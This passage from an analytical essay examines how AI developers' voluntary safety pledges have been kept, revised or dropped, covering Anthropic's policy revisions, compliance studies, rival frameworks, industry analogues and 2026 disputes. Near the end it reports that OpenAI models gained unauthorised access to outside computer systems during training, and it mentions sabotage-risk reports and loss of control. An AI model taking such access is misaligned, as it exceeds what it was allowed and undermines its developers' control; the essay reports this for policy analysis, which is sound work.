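The promise to match careful competitors' safeguards, with a delay if necessary, applies only if there is strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one. The remaining situation, which the policy calls "general upleveling", arises when one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. If a rival found a cheap filter that blocked twice as many requests for help with weapons, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it but would not necessarily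 have to delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead with a highly capable model, and its safeguards need another five months. If it stops and its rival continues at the same speed, the lead shrinks by a month every month. The policy does not specify how long a lead must be to count as significant. If a lead of one month is too short, Anthropic may go ahead after two months, with three months of safety work unfinished. If any lead is significant, it may go ahead just before the end of the third month. The safeguards are not ready in either case. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have waited all five months and released its model two months after its rival.

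The delay each version would require also depends on the rival's safeguards. The table shows the minimum delay in months on a strict reading of each text, assuming that the model crosses the relevant threshold in every version and that there is no extreme emergency.

| Version | Rival's safeguards are weak | Rival's safeguards are strong | Anthropic cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
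| 2.0 to 2.2 | Less than 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.0 | Less than 3 | 5 | Less than 3 |

If a rival is careless, version 3.0 requires about as much as the versions just before it, because their exception would have released Anthropic as soon as the rival was about to pass the threshold. If the rival's safeguards are strong, Anthropic has to match them and wait the full five months. The versions differ when Anthropic doesn't know how good the rival's safeguards are. The earlier versions made Anthropic wait unless it could show that a rival was careless, while version 3.0 lets it go ahead unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Williams and Freund describe the same change as a lower starting point, because Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and relax them if others did not follow, but now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has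 a clear lead.

Uncertainty is also the most likely situation. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies. Even the three-month lead in the example might not require Anthropic to wait, because it is hard to claim clear evidence that no one will have a similar model "soon" if a rival will have one in three months. American developers' leads are usually this short, so the promise to use a lead for safety may seldom apply.

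The pledge also applies only to highly capable models. A model that helped experts design a new pandemic but did little to speed up research would not be covered, however large Anthropic's lead. Karnofsky has described these promises as mainly a signal of the company's intentions, with limited benefits and drawbacks, which seems fair.

### Four more revisions by July

Version 3.1, which followed on 2 April 2026, added that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company accurately called this a clarification, since it was already free to pause and a promise to consider pausing does not oblige it to pause.

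The same revision redefined a highly capable model. Version 3.0 had defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under version 3.1, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualified if AI progress became twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, provided that automated research was a plausible cause and could speed progress up further.

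By July, Anthropic had found a problem with this comparison. If a chip shortage would have halved the speed of progress but AI tools kept it steady, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, though no faster than before. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic decided that such a case would not cross the threshold. This is sensible because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress might stay steady. But the change also narrows the promises to delay, which apply only above that threshold. The wording could soon matter, given METR's estimate from inside Anthropic that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before.

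Other revisions made outside scrutiny easier. Version 3.2, in late April, allowed the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose when it had removed material from the public version of a report, but let it show the complete text to as few as 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance. None of the four revisions up to July restored the promise to pause. Anthropic updated the policy again in August.

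### Why Anthropic changed it

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest. The policy gives a more specific reason, a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument resembles Polborn's model, in which the least careful player determines everyone's risk. Both are weaker if one company's restraint influences the others.

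Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason to TIME. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, he said that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns, suggesting that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

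But no competitor had forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and falling behind. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it seemed likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Similarly, in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, a rule that looked best years in advance looks worse as the time to apply it approaches. Karnofsky's account supports this reading. He says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that he could see no way to build the required security in that time without a pause, perhaps of years, or a comparable slowdown.

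Anthropic also complained that the old policy affected its own judgement. Crossing a threshold could bring very expensive requirements or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to find that a model had crossed one. An episode from February 2026 shows how this could happen. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished that threshold.

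The timing fits Anthropic's claim that the old rule distorted its assessments, but it would fit equally well if Anthropic had removed a test it expected to fail. But Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day, so it was not trying to avoid the subject altogether.

The people bound by the promise were able to replace it, and they gave competition as a main reason. The texts cannot establish how much competition actually mattered. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says that for him the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. Weaker prospects for regulation probably contributed too, since Anthropic wrote the original policy hoping that governments would eventually impose similar rules on everyone.

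Williams and Freund describe two ways Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause. It could have actually paused, or it could have used the exception for careless rivals when the time came. They think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky expects that a pause in 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist while helping its rivals raise money and recruit staff. Both predictions are reasonable, but nobody has been able to test them. The threat of a pause might also have led to better safeguards than anyone expected, as it seems to have done with the filters against weapons requests.

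If competition was the problem, regulation that covers every developer is the obvious remedy. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less to obtain it than its own argument requires. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast. They were alluding to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Habryka says some employees also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He says they treated the RSP as a firm commitment even when he questioned vaguer promises that Anthropic had supposedly made.

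When a critic complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the sentence in bold. He called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and had never claimed that Anthropic would not move them. His words can be read that way, but someone who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know whether it will, so it would have been more informative to add that Anthropic might change the policy first.

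Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that policies like the RSP were never mainly meant to bring about a voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies to improve their safeguards, and to give regulators practices that they could later make compulsory. His earlier report on if-then commitments supports this account, since he suggested there that companies include an escape clause letting them stop complying if someone who was not complying came close to building a more capable model. In its original proposal for such policies, METR also allowed exceptions, but wanted any company that used one to state openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

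This shows that Karnofsky has not changed his story, and Habryka agrees. It is a much weaker defense of Anthropic, because Karnofsky did not work there when it published version 1.0. Instead of the broad escape clause he had proposed, the company adopted a narrow exception for emergencies and a footnote rejecting the comparison with rivals. Karnofsky himself wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

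Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They argue that the exception for rivals made every commitment in the old policy conditional in principle, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They disliked version 3.0 at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. Their argument about the exception is strong for the versions from October 2024 onwards but weak for the 2023 text, whose exception covered almost nothing less than an imminent global catastrophe. They also accept that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct it.

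thezvi agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, and says that hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause just because it had once said it would. He still thinks that the company broke promises on which people had relied, and that a good reason for breaking a promise does not remove the obligation to answer for it. Some critics say that people chose jobs partly because of the RSP. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

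Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0 of the RSP, says that much of the original text, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thinks this showed "pretty poor judgement", including on his part. He accepts that the RSP played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety, though he thinks talk of not advancing the frontier of AI mattered more. These admissions go against his and his employer's interests, so they deserve more weight than either side's general claims about what everyone understood.

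Thomas also says that staff could read discussion of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 in the following months, and both still opened by calling the RSP a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic may not have decided on the change by then, since thezvi reports that the Board approved the new version only shortly before its release. But outsiders could not have known that the company was considering whether to drop its central promise.

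On the available evidence, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise required it to do so. It had always reserved the right to change the policy, but people who thought this meant adjusting the details had good reason to feel misled when it removed the central commitment. Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, because he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year. That shows the old policy was hard to change, but the obstacles were inside the company, and no outsider could have blocked the revision.

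The two sides also disagree about how people should react to future revisions. Karnofsky would like readers to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. thezvi replies that anger at broken commitments was what enforced them. He has a point, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise with no fine attached risks little besides its reputation. If the public forgives every revision that comes with a reasonable explanation, the company can protect its reputation by explaining itself well.

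thezvi now treats everything in the RSP as a statement of intent, and objects when Anthropic employees still describe its contents as commitments. He expects the company to go ahead with almost any model if stopping would be expensive. But he has also named the evidence that would change his mind: if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself, he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong.

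## How well voluntary pledges are kept

Anthropic's pledge is a single case, and the company may not be typical, since it publishes every version of its policy. Researchers have also scored larger groups of companies on how well they kept promises to governments. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

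*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company had described its security for the weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. Two of the researchers separately answered the 30 questions for each of 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

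The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten companies scored 53% (IBM) or lower, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
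| Label or trace AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and safety | 64% | 1 |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 1 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 2 |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | 35% | 2 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 |

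(The paper gives two figures for model weights. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the detailed table.)

The 92% figure overstates compliance, because half the companies made no audio or image models and many of them passed automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Ten of the 30 questions, those on testing models, sharing information and protecting weights, bear most directly on catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfied nine of these, Google and Microsoft six, Amazon and Meta five, and the other companies between one and four. The six companies closest to building dangerous models therefore did better than the average suggests, though two of them met only half.

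A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have done the work without publishing it. Companies have an obvious reason to withhold security details, since a full account of how they guard their model weights would help a thief. Anthropic's zero for helping with society's greatest challenges probably reflects its published documents more than its conduct. Other scores are generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that Meta's encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse.

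Even a perfect score would not show that a company can hold an absolute limit, because none of the eight commitments requires withholding a model. A developer could test a model, find that it helps people make biological weapons, report this to the government and release it anyway without losing a point.

### The promise made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework explaining how they would stay below them. If they could not reduce the risk enough, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The pledge made no exception for competition. It is the closest that so many developers have come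 to making an absolute commitment together, though each company chose its own thresholds.

By December 2025, only 12 of the 20 companies (60%) had kept the simplest part of the promise, which was to publish a framework. Six had published none, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks. Two others had published something different: IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung produced a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had reported in February 2025, when the frameworks were due, that most of the original 16 signatories had fallen short on at least one part of the promise.

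Most of the leading American developers were among the 12, so the gap matters less than it looks from the percentage. But all three Chinese signatories were among the six that had produced nothing, and two other important Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. An American company that wanted a reason to relax its own framework could cite these five companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Abu Dhabi company G42 with 24%. The median was 18%. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management and had helped to write G42's framework. A company that copied the best existing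 practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have tripled their scores by borrowing from competitors. The other 46 points may depend on methods that nobody has developed yet.

These scores measure how strong and specific the promises are, not whether companies keep them. A vague promise scores badly but is the easiest kind to keep, because hardly anything would count as breaking it.

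None of the 12 frameworks contains a complete risk limit, with numbers for both the harm and its likelihood. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept. Two people could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether the company had broken its promise, and OpenAI's framework would not settle the question.

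### What other frameworks say about rivals

Between the Seoul summit and the end of 2025, several signatories published frameworks that let them change their safeguards in response to competitors' behaviour. Anthropic added such a clause in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

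OpenAI set conditions for using this clause. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are useful, especially the public acknowledgment, which would make the clause embarrassing to use. But suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose filters block 50%. OpenAI could lower its standard to 55% and still be more protective than the rival. If the next rival blocked only 30%, OpenAI could lower its standard again. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would decide whether it had been met, and each small increase in risk looks harmless compared with what rivals have already done.

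The table compares four frameworks as they stood in 2025, based mainly on the reading by Stelling and colleagues.

| Framework | What it says about rivals | What it says about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Promises to "halt further development" of models at its highest danger level until it has safeguards for them |
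| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May take into account how little risk it adds compared with competitors when deciding on a release | Makes no firm promise |
| Meta, February 2025 | Applies its threshold only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Promises to stop development if safeguards fail |
| xAI, August 2025 | Has no explicit clause that the researchers identify | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

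None of these pledges is an unconditional commitment to stop. OpenAI's comes closest, but its clause about rivals also covers its highest danger level. Meta clearly promises to stop, but on a plain reading the word "uniquely" could cancel that promise if a rival had already released a model capable of the same attack, because Meta's model would then not be the only one that made the attack possible. xAI promises too little to need an exception for competition. It would consider a temporary shutdown only if the risk were "material and unjustifiable", and even then it says only that it "may" act.

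Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI half marks on the criterion for halting development, and every other company less. The xAI score looks generous. They assessed Anthropic's policy, the best-scoring framework, before the February 2026 revision removed its promise to pause. OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to its post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

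These clauses don't necessarily break the Seoul promise. The signatories agreed to stop if they could not keep risk below their thresholds, but they were free to choose thresholds that measured risk against what competitors had already released. That freedom greatly weakens the promise, because each company can let the others' behaviour determine what level of risk is intolerable.

Developers have a reasonable case for comparing their models' risks with those from rivals' models. A filter on one company's model does little good if anyone can get the same instructions from a rival's model, and it also blocks some harmless requests from biologists. The comparison makes less sense for loss of control, because a second uncontrollable system adds danger even if one already exists. None of the clauses in the table clearly makes this distinction.

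### Promises that weakened between versions

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both weakened some of their promises. In February 2025, xAI had committed to outside tests of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, xAI had dropped the commitment to outside tests and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities. An earlier draft had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework a month later omitted them. xAI also released Grok 4 without the safety test report that the framework had promised.

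Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. One threshold in its earlier version was AI substantially accelerating AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The September 2025 version compared progress with "historical rates", which is much more open to interpretation. The company had also promised that it "will" update its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe, through further testing and new analysis of threats. It now wrote that it "may" do so if it considered this necessary. The new version was broader in one respect, because it added harmful manipulation to the dangers it covered.

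Neither company explained these changes in the detail that Anthropic did in 2026. Some changes may have corrected poorly chosen thresholds, and internal practice can improve even as public wording becomes vaguer. Outsiders can't tell whether either happened, which is a reason for companies to publish a list of changes with reasons. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described OpenAI's new text as more sensibly organised but "not much of a commitment" in substance, because the text did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

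### Google's promise about weapons

Google once had a much clearer limit. In June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company published AI principles. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. Google would weigh benefits against risks for other uses with a material risk of harm, but the ban on weapons made no exception for benefits or for what competitors did.

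On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a more complex geopolitical landscape. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. Under the new principles, Google is to weigh benefits against risks in every case.

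Google's promise had lasted more than six years. It banned a kind of act instead of a level of risk, so employees could tell fairly easily whether the company was complying. Google still withdrew it, but because the promise was clear, the withdrawal was obvious, and newspapers reported it immediately. If Google had promised only to use AI "responsibly" in military work, it could have changed its policy in the same way without rewriting the promise.

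Google's explanation shows that the company considered competition an acceptable public reason for dropping an absolute limit, but not how much competition influenced the decision. Other changes may have contributed. Military budgets for AI had grown, a new US administration had taken office two weeks earlier, and employees had less bargaining power than in 2018.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

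AI pledges are too recent for anyone to measure whether they prevent harm, but older industries have kept records for long enough to check theirs. The chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American trade association made the programme a condition of membership in 1989. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, but the association did not publish each company's performance, required no outside inspection in the early years, and had no practice of expelling members who fell short.

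In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. They used the emissions that American factories have to report to the government, adjusted for the toxicity of each chemical and the size and type of each factory. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. After the programme began, both groups became cleaner, but members improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggested that without penalties, a programme like this attracts companies that want the reputation it gives them without making the improvements it asks for.

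In a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. But in a companion paper, they found that membership cut industrial accidents by more than two-thirds.

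The likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. A programme that spreads good practice can help companies do what is already in their interest, even without penalties. An AI developer already has strong reasons to stop thieves from copying its weights, so shared security standards may work much as the accident codes did. But it would suffer only a tiny share of the harm from a pandemic, so the pollution results are a better guide to how well pledges to prevent one would work.

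American nuclear operators set up a much stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. INPO inspects each plant for a couple of weeks roughly every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other plants. It shares the plant's grade with the chief executives of the other operators but not with the public. The title of Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), comes from the executives' belief that one company's accident could shut down the whole industry.

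The results were much better than those for pollution from chemical plants. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, and about one or fewer by the mid-1990s. INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after the same accident. Every operator was also a member of INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

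One episode in Rees's account suggests how much INPO depended on the government regulator. For years, INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and its managers did little in response. In March 1987, the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

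The nuclear industry's mutual insurer also made INPO membership a condition of coverage and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. An operator that ignored the inspectors could therefore pay more for insurance even without an accident, and one that left INPO could lose its coverage. By contrast, a chemical company that neglected Responsible Care risked little more than disapproval.

The operators also had less to gain from neglecting safety than AI developers do. In the 1980s, most were regional monopolies whose prices were set by state regulators, so a plant in Georgia lost no customers by teaching a plant in Ohio how to avoid a fault. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of a safety problem may reveal how a model works. INPO's inspectors also had decades of engineering knowledge about what makes a reactor safe, and nobody has equivalent knowledge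 about advanced AI.

From the late 1990s, about half of American nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that competed to sell electricity on the open market. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared them with reactors that had stayed under price regulation, and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. A reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown, so the new owners had a financial reason to prevent faults, and they still had the same safety regulator. This is encouraging for AI safety work that makes products more reliable, but much less relevant to a limit whose only effect is to delay a profitable model.

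### What compliance scores can show about causes

In the White House study, the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. These gaps don't establish that signing early or joining the forum makes companies keep their promises, because other differences between the companies could explain them. The early signatories were mostly the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports, and four of them founded the forum that month. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

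Self-selection can also work in the opposite direction, as it did among chemical companies. If dirtier firms are keener to join a programme, a simple comparison of emissions will make the programme look worse than it is. King and Lenox therefore looked at how quickly companies improved as well as how clean they were. The White House study has no equivalent because it did not score the companies before they signed, or any similar companies that never signed.

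Another weakness of compliance rates, when companies write their own promises, is that they don't measure how much a pledge changes what a company does. Suppose one company promises ten things it already does and keeps all ten promises. Another promises ten difficult things and keeps six, two of which it would have done anyway. Only the second company's pledge had any effect, since it led to four useful things that would not otherwise have been done. Ranking the two by compliance would reward the wrong company and encourage both to promise less next time.

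Some of these problems can be fixed. Wang and colleagues want companies to report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway. Someone would need to check a company's answer to the second question, but even a dated list of its practices from before the pledge would help. Researchers could also compare a company's practices just before and after a revision to its framework, such as Google DeepMind's in September 2025.

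Comparing types of institution is harder still. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) assessed six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and judged the voluntary commitments to have the weakest design. The systems they cover are also among the most capable and the hardest to inspect. Rost acknowledges that six cases and one assessor are too few to tell whether oversight is weak because the technology is difficult to oversee or because the companies designed the oversight to be weak.

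These AI studies include almost no cases in which keeping a pledge required a large sacrifice, which is their most serious gap as evidence about absolute limits. They mostly record whether a company published a document, ran a test or joined a forum, none of which is expensive for a firm with billions in revenue. None of them follows a company that reached its own threshold without adequate safeguards and had to decide whether to give up a release. The studies therefore cannot distinguish a promise to stop that has never applied from one that a company would keep despite large losses.

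## Refusals and pauses under pressure in 2026

The studies of voluntary pledges include almost no decisions in which a company gave up much, but OpenAI and Anthropic both made some in 2026. Anthropic lost a government customer over limits it refused to drop. Both companies also interrupted training and withheld finished models from the public, for between 11 days and about four months.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

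Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but the contract still barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the Trump administration calls the defence secretary), told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts.

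Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to date the events that followed. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new wording. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. They also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

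The government carried out the first threat. Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

The contract was worth roughly four days of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors may have cost more, since a company that has to remove Claude from its defence work may drop it entirely rather than run two systems. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the next quarter, so the penalty didn't cripple the business. Its executives couldn't have known that in February, when they had three days to decide.

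OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, which Altman announced late on 27 February. OpenAI accepted wording that allowed use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. A few days later, after criticism from its own staff and others, it added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans. Musk's xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits.

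The Pentagon found a replacement almost at once, much as the employer would have in Williams's story about George the chemist. But the refusal may have affected the terms, because OpenAI made an effort to show that its own agreement contained similar limits.

### What the courts decided

The government had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged it in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the narrower law, which applies only if an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

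On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled two to one for the Pentagon. It applied a 2018 procurement law covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate how a product works. The majority reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law allowed the government to blacklist a contractor for enforcing its restrictions honestly and openly.

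On the majority's reading, a developer could face exclusion for training its model to refuse dangerous requests. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials, from Republican and Democratic administrations, objected that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

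The Pentagon also has a reasonable concern, because an army can't easily depend on software whose supplier decides which lawful orders the software will carry out. But the Pentagon could have addressed that by buying from someone else, and it went further by banning its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic's own warnings have also helped its opponents. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier models in support of the Pentagon.

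Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued, among other things, that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, nearly nine months after the February deadline for Anthropic to accept the disputed wording. Morse expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

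### Why a use is easier to refuse than a model

Anthropic could hold these two limits without slowing its research. It lost one customer but kept training new models for all the others, whereas a company that refuses to build a model gives up all the sales it would have made from that model.

A limit on use also requires less judgement than a promise to train only safe models, because the contract either contained the two prohibitions or did not. The public court record shows what Anthropic refused and how the government responded.

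The refusal did less to reduce catastrophic risk, however. The Pentagon could buy another model, and a thief could still steal Claude. Mass surveillance of Americans would be a grave abuse but not a catastrophe on the scale of mass death.

Anthropic's two limits were not equally firm. In his public refusal, Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable, and he allowed that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. If models became reliable enough, Anthropic could drop its limit on autonomous weapons without contradicting him.

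### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, each time after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. The August pause affected reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

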